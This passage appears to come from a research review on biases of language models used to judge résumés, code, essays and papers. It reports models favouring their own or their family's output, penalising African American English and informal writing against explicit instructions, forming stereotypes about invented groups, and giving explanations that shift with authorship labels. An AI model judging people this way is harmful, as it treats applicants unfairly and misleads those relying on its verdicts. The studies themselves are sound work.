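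But a program that is moderately hard for 12 evaluators to judge on average may be especially hard for the model that wrote it. GPT-5 overlooked the bug when it wrote the program and may overlook it again for the same reason. An employer would still have to worry about this leniency towards its own errors, but it would not show that GPT-5 favours text because GPT-5 wrote it. When the checks were simpler, such as whether an answer contained any commas, only two of the 12 models had a ratio clearly above 1, and GPT-5 wasn't one of them.

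### Reasoning first and voting

Chen and Wei's team found that evaluators backed their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. Models trained to reason at length did best. Roytburg and colleagues, who used the equally wrong answer as a control, found a less consistent benefit. On the multiple-choice questions, the excess was smaller with reasoning for all five models they tested, falling from 23 to 10 points for Llama 3.3 70B. On maths, it was larger for three of the five, rising from about −3 to 18 points for Qwen2.5 14B. The tests with and without reasoning used different numbers of questions, so the comparison is rough.

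Pombal and colleagues varied how much reasoning GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did before checking simple instructions. More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference, although the estimates for GPT-5 were too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

Voting helped more. When five models from different developers voted on whether each program passed, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20 to about 4. It stayed above 1 partly because evaluators from different developers sometimes passed the same failing programs.

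### Preference within a model family

A job applicant probably won't use the same model as the employer, but may well use a related one. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass a failing program written by the related model gpt-oss-120b as one written by an unrelated model. Related models may have similar blind spots, so this result has the same two explanations as GPT-5's leniency towards its own programs.

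*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied family preference on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. It used four families of downloadable models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. An evaluator from each family compared pairs of answers from the four families to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. No model judged its own answers.

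The obvious measure of family preference is how much more often an evaluator picks its own family's answers than other families' answers. Across the four families, this measure followed the quality of the answers almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95). Qwen, which gave the best answers, looked strongly biased, with a gap of 16 points, and Yi, which gave the worst, looked unbiased.

Awuni and colleagues instead held the answers fixed and changed the evaluator. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen evaluator and 54.4% on average from the other three. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi evaluator and 42.1% from the others. Both families therefore gained 7.6 points when the evaluator came from the same family, though Yi's preference had been harder to see because its answers were weak. Gemma gained 8.4 points and Llama 3.4, and the average gain across the four families was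 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

Żatuchin's reanalysis of the shopping, paper and film data used similar logic but found little or no extra preference for text from the evaluator's own model. The family preference here is larger, even though the evaluators reversed 55% of their choices when the answers were reordered, and such reversals tend to hide a preference.

This method removes differences in quality that all the evaluators recognise, but Qwen's evaluator might notice real merits in Qwen's answers that the others miss. To test this, the researchers added human verdicts on 248 pairs to their statistical model, and the family preference didn't shrink. This check is imprecise, because the two annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs they labelled. The text's predictability to the evaluator accounts for much of the statistical association. Predictability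 is therefore a possible cause of the preference, and experiments on style can test it more directly.

### Equal quality without an answer key

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to measure this bias without answer keys or human verdicts. They had 20 models answer 100 questions and two others, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. They then counted how often each model picked its own answer over an equally good one in both orders of presentation, and subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs of answers by other models.

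Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answers 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −23 points.

It is doubtful that the answers in each pair were equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, twice the margin that defines equal quality. On pairs chosen to be difficult, three human experts agreed with the method about 80% of the time on whether the two answers were equally good.

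A more serious weakness is that the baseline measures how consistently an evaluator chooses between other models' answers, but not how much *other evaluators* like the answers of the model being tested. LongCat will look biased towards itself if its answers have a quality that most evaluators like and the two scoring models undervalue, and Claude will look biased against itself if most evaluators dislike something about its answers. Awuni and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing several evaluators on the same answers. Yang and colleagues' numbers are therefore weaker evidence of self-preference, although the negative results count against the idea that every model favours itself.

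### Applying these results to gatekeeping

Résumés, product listings and essays have no answer key. Chen and Wei's team argue that their findings should still apply to such texts, because self-preference comes from how a model works and because many subjective tasks have checkable parts, such as the factual claims in a persuasive essay.

Pombal and colleagues' results give only limited support to this argument. They also had the 12 models grade medical advice, using criteria that included tone and communication. GPT-5 again favoured its own answers, with a ratio of 1.5. But the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 1.8 on programming to 0.9 on medical advice, and that for gpt-oss-120b fell from 6 to 1. These falls may be partly artificial, because a model will look less biased when its own verdicts help to set the standard. Medical advice had no answer key, so the researchers used the majority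 vote of five models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b but not GPT-5.

The larger limitation is that these experiments almost always compare models with other models. Even a perfect measure of self-preference would tell us little about how an evaluator treats an applicant who writes without a model. The control makes this worse because the equally wrong answer it uses for comparison also comes from a model, so any general preference for AI-style text cancels out in the subtraction. Suppose an evaluator backs its own wrong answers 40% of the time, another model's 35% of the time, and a person's equally wrong answers 15% of the time. The measured bias would be 5 points, which leaves out the other model's 20-point advantage over the person.

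Researchers could fill this gap by adding wrong answers that people wrote. For hiring, they could invent candidates whose relative merit they know, as Chen and Xiao did, and have both people and models describe each one. They could then count how often an evaluator picks the weaker candidate when a model described that candidate and a person described the stronger one, and compare that with how often it does so when the roles are swapped.

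## Experiments that change the label, the style or the information

An answer key can show that an evaluator made the wrong choice, but not why. One way to look for the reason is to change a single thing and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers have varied the author's name on a text, the kind of English it uses, and how much the evaluator knows about the candidate. Only some of these experiments help separate a taste from a belief, and the design best suited to this comes from research on gender.

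### Human and AI labels on the same text

In 1947 the French writer Raymond Queneau told the same story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. For *The human-authorship halo*, the study of literary style mentioned earlier, GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of them. Then 556 people and 13 models chose the version that better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw the true authors' names, and others saw the names swapped. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

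| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels on the same texts moved the models' choices by 34 percentage points and people's by 14. All 13 models moved in the same direction. Their shift was about as large with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. Every pair had one label of each kind, so the 34 points combine a penalty for the AI label with a bonus for the human one.

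The models also explained their choices, and the explanations often changed with the labels. In the Cockney exercise, the published translation spelled out the accent phonetically, while GPT-4 mostly used slang words. Models chose GPT-4's version 23% of the time with correct labels and 90% of the time with swapped labels. One explanation written under correct labels praised the published translation's "deep commitment" to the accent, while one written under swapped labels called it "caricatured". In a larger set of explanations, when a model discussed rule-following under both sets of labels, its argument switched to favour the other text 30% of the time, compared with 9% when it discussed clarity. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not describe what caused the choices.

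An evaluator could mark down AI-labelled text because it prefers human authorship or because it treats the label as evidence of poorer work. One exercise bans the letter "e", a rule that people can easily check. GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times and the translation never did, yet models chose GPT-4's version 64% of the time when it was labelled as human and 29% when it was labelled as AI. Language models are bad at inspecting individual letters, and one of the evaluators credited GPT-4 with "effectively omitting" the "e". Because the rule was hard for them to check, the models may have relied on the label as evidence of quality, in which case their choices would reflect a belief about AI writing rather than a preference for human authorship.

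### "Your own" and "another language model"

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a different pair of labels on ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To keep writing style out of the experiment, they had each model choose 20 ready-made sentences from a pool of 200 as material for a story, without writing anything itself. The models then scored these selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

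For each evaluator, the researchers found pairs of sentence selections, one made by the evaluator and one by another model, that it had scored almost equally without labels. The evaluator then scored each selection twice more, once labelled as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Scores averaged about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, and who had actually chosen the sentences made almost no difference. All ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label. Eight of the ten scored selections lower when told that another language model had made them than when given no label.

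In a smaller test with research proposals, the "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 and overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A simple preference for one's own work should raise all three. The mixed pattern looks more like a belief that such proposals are usually original but hard to carry out. The differences are small, though, and a preference could still account for part of them.

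### A name in the filename

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Claude". Popov asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four documents written without AI help, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each model scored each combination of document and filename 152 times.

Popov's estimates imply that replacing "Sergey" with the name of an AI system lowered a document's score by about 0.15 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.25 with Gemini, and made no difference on average with Claude. Popov's main comparison combines "Sergey" with the file that had no name in it, which Claude scored lowest, so Claude seems to favour AI labels there by 0.12 points.

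In a second experiment, the evaluators scored 90 texts by models from the same three companies. All three evaluators scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under AI names than under human names. The penalty is small, but the scores were also close together. In the first experiment, every score was between 2.5 and 6.8.

The effects on single documents were much larger than the averages. Claude scored an economics exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, and a book extract 0.56 points lower. Only about 18% of the label-driven variation in Claude's scores for model-written texts was consistent across texts, compared with roughly 63% for the other two evaluators. The way a text was submitted also mattered. When Popov pasted in the exam answer, the Claude label raised its average score from 3.56 to 4.25. In a similar run with uploaded files, the label lowered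 it from 4.77 to 4.49. Claude's results therefore don't point to a stable taste or a stable belief about AI authors.

### Favouring AI style but not AI authors

In these experiments, telling machine evaluators that an AI wrote the text usually weakened their preference for model-written products and résumés. If loyalty to AI authors caused that preference, the label should have strengthened it. The closest result to loyalty is that models scored work higher when it was labelled as their own, but most of the same models penalised work labelled as another model's.

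*The human-authorship halo* contains one clear case in which models both favoured AI text and marked it down when it was labelled as AI. In its science-fiction exercise, models chose GPT-4's version 79% of the time without labels, 46% with correct labels and 85% with swapped ones. The researchers picked out this exercise as an illustration, and it had fewer than 40 choices under each set of labels. Across a second experiment, in which 14 models wrote and judged the texts, evaluators chose the AI version 54.5% of the time without labels and 39.9% with correct ones. The preference for unlabelled AI text is slight here, so the strong evidence for a preference for AI style still comes from the shopping and résumé experiments, which used no labels.

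Together, the two kinds of experiment suggest that unlabelled AI text benefits from something in its wording that has little to do with its author's identity. They also suggest that an applicant who admits to using a language model may lose an advantage that one who says nothing would keep. However, the penalty may not be the same for résumés as for literary exercises. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which models ranked text labelled as an expert's highest, then text labelled as human, then text labelled as a language model's, and text by unknown authors last. Under that ranking, admitting to AI use would be better than leaving the author unknown.

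### Predictable text

One suggestion about the wording is that models favour text they find predictable. A language model works by estimating the probability of each possible next word. (Strictly, the units are "tokens", which can be parts of words.) Researchers measure how predictable a whole text is by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of the logarithms of the words' probabilities)

If a model gave every word in a text a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10, and at 1/50 it would be 50. Lower perplexity means a more predictable text.

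In 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed that evaluators prefer their own text because they favour low-perplexity text, and a model tends to write words to which it assigns high probability. This could also explain AI–AI bias. Models trained on similar data will assign high probability to similar words, so another model's prose may have lower perplexity for them than a person's. The same mechanism would explain why evaluators from different companies agree so closely on which listings they prefer.

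The later evidence is mixed. Awuni and colleagues found a correlation between predictability and family preference, which supports the hypothesis, but predictable prose may also be clearer, and that could explain the preference.

Chae and colleagues argue that their experiment counts against the idea that evaluators give higher scores to what is familiar. Each of the ten models chose story ingredients in a recognisable way, and a simple program could identify which model had made a selection with 51% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. If familiarity raised scores, evaluators should have scored their own selections higher. But after the researchers adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each evaluator was, this advantage was close to zero. That result left out two evaluators that gave nearly everything the same few scores. Including them gave an advantage of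 0.18 points, but a further analysis that let the bias differ between evaluators found no significant advantage.

This is good evidence that familiar *ideas* are not enough to produce self-preference. It is much weaker evidence about predictable *wording*, which is what the hypothesis is about, because the experiment removed that feature by drawing every selection from the same pool of sentences. The researchers also didn't report how predictable the evaluators found each selection.

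Popov's second experiment did use model-written prose. When the filenames contained no names, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than the results for other evaluators and texts would predict, and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's 0.55 points higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower. If its own family's prose is also more predictable to Claude, which seems likely, predictability can't be the only influence on its scores. The result fits the earlier comparison of 20 models by Yang and colleagues, in which about as many models marked their own answers down as up.

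A more direct test would give evaluators pairs of human-written texts that were equally good but differed in perplexity. The hypothesis would be much better supported if evaluators favoured the more predictable text in each pair, and if their preference for AI text disappeared when the human text was just as predictable. The cause would then be close to a taste for a feature of the prose that carries no information about the candidate.

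### Whether models recognise their own writing

The main rival explanation of self-preference is that models recognise their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that recognition and self-preference were correlated, but this doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. A third factor could produce both, such as a distinctive style that the model easily identifies and also rates highly.

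The experiment with story ingredients partly fits the recognition hypothesis, because the preference was absent when evaluators had no obvious way to recognise their own selections and appeared when those selections were labelled as theirs. But the researchers didn't ask the models to identify their unlabelled selections, so we don't know whether they could. Being told that a selection is theirs may also affect models differently from noticing a familiar turn of phrase.

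Popov's results fit less well. When model-written texts carried no names, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its own family's work a 0.34-point advantage. When Popov put names in the filenames, labelling that work as ChatGPT's instead of a rival's added only 0.02 points. For Gemini, the equivalent label added 0.16 points. Either these models had already recognised the texts, so the label gave them little new information, or most of the advantage doesn't depend on recognition.

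Recognition is a much weaker explanation for AI–AI bias. If evaluators recognised that a machine had written a text and treated it as they treat text with an AI label, they would usually mark it down. In the Queneau experiment, models chose unlabelled AI text 49% of the time and correctly labelled AI text 30% of the time. So they either didn't recognise the unlabelled text as AI-written or didn't treat it as they treated the labelled text. A preference that doesn't depend on recognising the author is also hard to remove by telling a model to ignore who wrote the text, which may be why that instruction had only a modest effect on two of the three models in the résumé experiment.

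### Varying how much a résumé reveals

None of the label experiments tests whether the label's effect comes from a belief or a taste by giving the evaluator better evidence about the candidate. In economic theory, such evidence shrinks the effect of a belief but not that of a taste.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, used this idea to study gender. They took 300 real résumés in healthcare, finance and construction and removed anything that revealed the applicant's gender. They made three versions of each, identical except that one gave the gender as male, one gave it as female and one didn't give it. Ten models scored every version from 0 to 10. The researchers also shortened the résumés to random pieces totalling about 10%, 40% and 60% of the original, and tested whether the gap between the male and female versions changed with the number of words.

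All ten models ranked the female versions higher on average, and the difference was statistically significant in at least one industry for seven of them. For eight of the ten, the gap didn't change significantly with résumé length, so the researchers called the bias taste-based. Claude 3 Sonnet's bias against men shrank as résumés got longer, which suggests that belief played a part. Llama 3 8B's small gap also changed with length, but it favoured men when résumés were very short.

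The conclusion about the other eight is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers compared the ranks of the three versions, not their scores. If the female version's lead shrank from four points to one, it would still rank first, and the rank gap would be the same. The test could therefore miss a large drop in bias unless the drop produced ties. They also set a very strict threshold for significance, which makes a real change easier to miss. Still, the method can detect an inference in some cases. When the researchers varied whether the applicant lived near the workplace, or had a job in the previous year, GPT-4o's bias clearly changed with résumé length.

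A gap that persists doesn't have to come from hostility towards men either. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) finds that language models favour female and Black candidates and penalise disabled ones, and traces the difference partly to alignment, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. A model might favour women because developers trained it to avoid the opposite bias. This preference would still count as a taste in the economic theory, because it is not an estimate of who would do the job better.

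### Beliefs that form after a few hires

A belief about a group can also form where there was none before. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had language models play a hiring game that psychologists had used with people. According to Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, the candidates belonged to four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. After each hire, the player learned whether the hire had succeeded.

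*AI招聘最隐蔽的偏见* ("The Most Hidden Bias in AI Hiring"; 快刀青衣, 2026) describes a hiring game in which every candidate, whatever their group, had a 90% chance of success in every job. Each game had 20 kinds of job and 40 rounds. The models soon began to reserve some jobs for some groups. In one example, a model hired a member of the Aima group as a teacher, who failed, then one as a refuse collector, who succeeded, and wrote that it now knew what Aima were good at. On an index of how strongly jobs were divided by group, models averaged 1.39 and people 0.84. Wu and colleagues found that newer and larger models divided the jobs more sharply.

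Four groups and 20 jobs make 80 combinations, so 40 hires could not test each combination even once. The models based their conclusions on one or two cases. Once a model stopped hiring Aima as teachers, it would get no more evidence to show that its first attempt had been bad luck. Most of the remedies the researchers tried had little effect, but rewarding the models for trying less familiar options reliably reduced the sorting.

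This points to mistaken belief more clearly than the other experiments do. The models could hardly have had a prior taste for or against groups that didn't exist, and 快刀青衣 reports that the direction of the bias varied from one run to the next. The bias also didn't lower the employer's success rate, because any assignment of candidates would have succeeded 90% of the time, so an employer who looked only at that rate would never have discovered the bias.

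An AI gatekeeper that remembers its earlier decisions could form a belief about AI-style applicants in the same way, after one or two of them did well or badly. In the shopping and résumé experiments, the models made one-off comparisons and got no feedback, so any belief behind their choices would have to come from training.

### An information test for AI-style text

No one seems to have published an information test like JobFair's for AI-style text. The closest is probably Pagan and colleagues' comparison of cover letters, in which the model that wrote the letter mattered less when evaluators also saw the résumé. We would expect this if the preference came from a belief, but the résumé was a different kind of evidence from the letter, and the study had no human-written letters.

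A proper test could use two summaries of each candidate, one written by a person and one by a model, with the same facts in both. The evaluator would see one summary and a plain table showing a tenth, half or all of the candidate's work-test results. If its preference for model-written summaries shrank towards zero as the table grew, that would suggest the preference came from a belief about the candidates, whereas a preference that stayed the same size would suggest a taste for the style. The evaluator would need to give fine-grained scores, because ranks or forced choices could hide the change, as they may have done in JobFair.

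### Informal English in graded work

Other experiments keep the author and the facts the same and change the English. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three altered versions of every answer, one with grammatical errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal maths answer includes "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Two models graded all the answers from 1 to 10, under instructions not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

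In mathematics and programming, the changes made little difference. The only statistically significant penalty was 0.40 points, from Qwen for non-native phrasing in maths. In essays, every change lowered the grade. These are the average losses in points:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

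The difference between subjects works a little like an information test. In maths, the grader can check whether the answer is right and doesn't need to infer anything from the English. Essays have no such check, and there the English strongly affects the mark. If the grader simply preferred formal prose or predictable text, it should have marked down the informal maths answers too. The pattern therefore suggests that the grader is acting on a belief about what the English indicates, although maths and essays differ in many other ways.

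Some of the essay penalty may be fair, because rewriting an argument in slang can make it less precise, even if it keeps every point. The researchers assumed the altered essays were as good as the originals and didn't have people grade them separately. Even so, the models didn't follow an explicit instruction about style, and a student with non-native phrasing would have lost around a mark out of ten.

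### Hedged and confident papers

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found a different result with scientific papers. In *Style Over Substance*, they took 504 papers submitted to a major AI conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways, with instructions not to change the scientific content. One version imitated the vocabulary and sentence patterns of native academic English, and another imitated those of non-native academic English, without adding mistakes. A third expressed more confidence, using words such as "clear", and a fourth expressed less, using words such as "appears". Six models then reviewed the papers. The table gives the percentage of papers for which each version received the higher score, and the rest were ties.

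| Reviewer | Confident | Hedged | Native | Non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 17 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 19 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 33 | 32 |
| Gemma 3 | 52 | 9 | 24 | 19 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36 | 10 | 19 | 17 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55 | 19 | 37 | 34 |

All six reviewers significantly favoured the confident versions, and none showed a significant preference between native and non-native English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version, and 3% only in their hedged version. Yet its scores agreed with human reviewers' scores slightly better than those agreed with each other, so good agreement with people doesn't rule out this kind of bias.

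The models mostly penalised excessive caution, so "reward for confidence" is a slightly misleading description. The hedged versions were the unusual ones, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, while only two scored the confident versions significantly above them.

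This penalty could come from a sensible belief that cautious wording in an ordinary paper can be a sign of weak evidence, since scientists often hedge for that reason. The inference fails in the experiment because a model added the caution without changing the evidence. It would also fail for authors who are cautious by habit. If language models write more confidently than people do, the same inference would favor their text, but this experiment can't show by how much, since a model rewrote every version.

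The result for non-native English is fairly reassuring. Three of the reviewers strongly favoured the native versions when the researchers told them to give substantial weight to style, so these reviewers could detect the difference. But the papers were polished and had no errors, and their subtle differences in vocabulary are a much milder test than the phrasing in the graded essays.

### African American English

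Dialect has much larger effects. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) found that the occupations language models associated most strongly with African American English tended to be less prestigious. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 more recent models yes-or-no questions about short texts written in both African American and standard American English. The two versions of each text had the same meaning.

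The share of "yes" answers was lower for self-introductions in African American English, by 77 percentage points when the question was whether the tone was professional, 69 points for whether the speaker was educated, and 31 points for whether the speaker was hireable. All 19 models had a gap in the same direction on all three questions. The first gap may partly reflect how people use the word "professional", which often implies standard English, but that doesn't explain the gap in hireability.

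Törnberg found the opposite when names, not dialect, indicated ethnicity. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 and 8 points respectively. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors most often look for and left the less visible kind alone. An employer who tested a screening model only by changing the names on résumés could therefore conclude that it treated Black applicants fairly, or even favored them, and miss the larger penalty for dialect.

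The format of the question also matters. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. Each pair expressed the same intention in the two kinds of English. The bias against African American English was greater when a model saw both tweets together than when it rated them separately, although this was less consistent in other versions of Llama. Naming the dialects increased the bias further.

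These experiments show a strong bias but not its cause. The bias may reflect a belief, if a model infers from dialect that a speaker has less education and is therefore less hireable. The model may also just rate the dialect lower. None of these studies varied how much information the models had about the speaker's qualifications.

### How much of the preference dialect can explain

Laurito and colleagues acknowledged that models might be reacting partly to signs of social background in human prose. Language models normally write in standard, fairly formal English, so an evaluator that penalises dialect, slang or non-native phrasing will choose AI text more often, even if it has no preference for AI style. Part of the apparent bias against human writers would then be a familiar bias against particular groups of people, and would be harder to defend morally.

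Dialect alone probably can't explain the largest results. Suppose an evaluator rejects every human text that contains dialect and otherwise chooses at random between human and AI text. If 10% of the human texts contained dialect, it would choose the AI text 55% of the time. Models chose GPT-4's product listings 89% of the time on average, and this evaluator would match that rate only if 78% of the sellers' listings contained dialect. To match GPT-4o's rate in the résumé experiment, about 98% of the applicants' summaries would have to contain it.

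This explanation is even less likely to apply to scientific abstracts. Authors edit them heavily, and in the peer-review experiment, the kind of non-native English that remains after editing had little effect.

The idea is more plausible if it covers informal writing in general, because far more people write informally than in any one dialect. Product listings by ordinary sellers and summaries by job applicants may well contain the fragments and casual phrases that lowered the essays' scores. This could account for a substantial part of the preference in those two settings, though no one has measured how much. The bias would be less targeted, since almost everyone writes informally at times, but it would still most disadvantage people who have had less practice with formal English.

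Researchers could measure this component by varying authorship and style separately. People and models would each describe the same candidates in formal and informal English, using the same facts, and evaluators would score all four versions. If informal text scored lower by the same amount whoever wrote it, and authorship made no further difference, the evaluators' preference would be for formal English. If they still preferred the model-written version when both versions were formal, they would be responding to something else in AI-style text.

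## Evidence from real hiring

An evaluator that favours AI-style applications makes a sound inference only if the people who send them do better work on average. Experiments with matched texts can't test this because their candidates never start a job. Two studies of online job markets tracked both what real applicants wrote and how employers later rated their work. People made the hiring decisions in both studies, so they are evidence about what good writing indicates about an applicant, not about how machines respond to it.

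### Clearer information or a lost signal

Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, describe two reasons why an employer might prefer a well-written résumé. In the clarity view, good writing makes the facts about an applicant easier to see. In the signalling view, good writing is a sign of ability. This idea goes back to the economist Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that effort can reveal ability if it is easier for able people. A tailored cover letter can then be useful even to an employer who doesn't care about letters, because only applicants who suit the job find it worth writing.

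The two views predict different effects from a tool that makes good writing easier. Suppose that half of all applicants are able workers worth $20 an hour to an employer, the other half are worth $10, and employers pay what they expect a worker to be worth. In the clarity view, only the able applicants have achievements that a clear résumé would reveal, and perhaps 40% of them write one. Employers pay these people $20. The remaining pool is 37.5% able, so employers pay its members $13.75. If a writing tool raises the 40% to 80%, employers judge more applicants correctly and pay them $20, while pay for the rest falls to $11.67 because fewer of them are able.

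In the signalling view, the same 40% of able applicants write a polished letter because the less able find it too much work. When a tool writes one for everybody, employers can no longer tell who is able, so they pay everyone $15.

The first calculation follows a model that Wiles and colleagues use to explain their results. The model assumes that a less able applicant can't produce a résumé that looks like an able applicant's, however easy writing becomes. That assumption is reasonable if applicants use a spelling checker, but doubtful if they use a language model that can add claims of its own, as language models did when they rewrote résumés in Pappalardo's experiment.

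### Writing help for new jobseekers

In June and July 2021, Wiles and colleagues ran an experiment with 480,948 people who were signing up to a large online labour market. Half, chosen at random, got a tool that underlined mistakes in their profile (which serves as a résumé on the platform) and suggested corrections. The tool also gave feedback on clarity and tone, but couldn't write anything itself. The main results cover the roughly 195,000 people who completed a profile and gained the platform's approval.

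The tool reduced the error rate by about 5%. Within a month, employers had hired 3.34% of the people who had it and 3.09% of those who didn't, an increase of 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). People with the tool didn't send more applications or ask for higher wages, so the difference seems to come from how employers responded to the profiles. Among those hired, people with the tool also earned 10% more per hour. Workers and employers hardly bargained, which suggests that employers were choosing different people rather than paying the same people more.

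Employers then rated the work privately on a ten-point scale. Workers who had used the tool averaged 8.56 and the others 8.63, a difference well within the margin of error. Employers were also about equally likely to rehire workers from either group. If the tool had hidden a useful signal, employers should have been disappointed by the workers they hired who had used it. Wiles and colleagues found no sign of this and concluded that the clarity view fits better.

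The ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the people hired with the tool would have found work without it. Only about 240 of the roughly 3,260 were hired because of it, and even much lower ratings for those 240 would barely change the average. If they account for the whole drop of 0.077 points, their average was about 7.6, about a point below everyone else's. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 3.2 points worse to 1.1 points better.

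Wiles and colleagues make a similar calculation and conclude that it would be surprising if the extra hires were a whole standard deviation (2.4 points) worse. But the extra hires could still have been noticeably worse. For comparison, workers with non-English profiles averaged 0.7 points less than workers with English ones. Wiles and colleagues also say that the study could rule out effects larger than 0.48 points. That figure applies to the difference between the two groups' averages, and the extra hires would have had to score about 6.5 points below the others to produce a difference that large.

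The experiment also removed only one error in twenty, which left most of each applicant's own prose in place, along with whatever employers could learn from it. The employers were choosing among many applicants who had no such tool, and they might have judged good writing differently if they had known that everyone had help.

Wiles and colleagues allow that writing may be a real signal in jobs where people write for a living, since their results for those workers were too imprecise to tell. In the first version of the paper, van Inwegen (who now publishes as Wiles), Munyikwa and Horton (2023) predicted that such tools would probably "ruin" writing as a signal even if it had once been a good one. In the version published in *Management Science* in 2025, they call writing "an imperfect signal of ability" but say it also helps employers judge ability. Wiles and Horton received funding from the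 platform where they ran the experiment.

### Tailored applications before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happened when tools that write whole applications arrived. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications those jobs received. People on the site bid for short jobs by submitting a price and a written proposal.

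Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, answer nine questions about each proposal to measure how well it fitted the job. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the job, and these counted double. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. A proposal that nearly copied another by the same person got no credit for tailoring. The total score runs from 0 to 18. They also estimated each applicant's effort from the time between opening the job page and applying, which averaged only a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

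The table compares the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the months from late March 2024. A "five-star result" means the worker completed the job and the employer gave the top rating.

| | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
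| Change in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point of score | +1.6 percentage points | +0.25 percentage points |
| Change in that chance if the applicant spent twice as long | +3.5 percentage points | +3.2 percentage points |

Before ChatGPT, a tailored proposal was evidence about the person who sent it, but by 2024 it no longer was. The later estimate of 0.25 is not significantly different from zero. It comes from only 1,659 hires, but its confidence interval (about −0.3 to 0.8) excludes the earlier figure. The time an applicant spent was nearly as good a predictor as before, but employers can't see that time and could no longer infer it from the score.

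These figures cover only people who got the job, which can make proposals look less informative than they are, because an employer who hires someone with a poor proposal has probably seen something else to like. But this distortion should have been larger before ChatGPT, when employers relied more on proposals, so it can't easily explain why the relationship disappeared afterwards.

The $15 figure shows that employers still preferred higher-scoring proposals in 2024, so the claim in the paper's abstract that they valued tailoring before language models "but not after" is slightly overstated.

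The best evidence about the cause comes from a tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023. It writes proposals for paying subscribers from the job description and the applicant's profile, and employers can't see who has used it. Proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, more than twice the average before ChatGPT. A worker who spent twice as long as usual on a proposal scored about 0.4 points higher before ChatGPT, but about 0.2 points lower when using the tool. Perhaps people who edit the draft remove some of the detail that raises the score.

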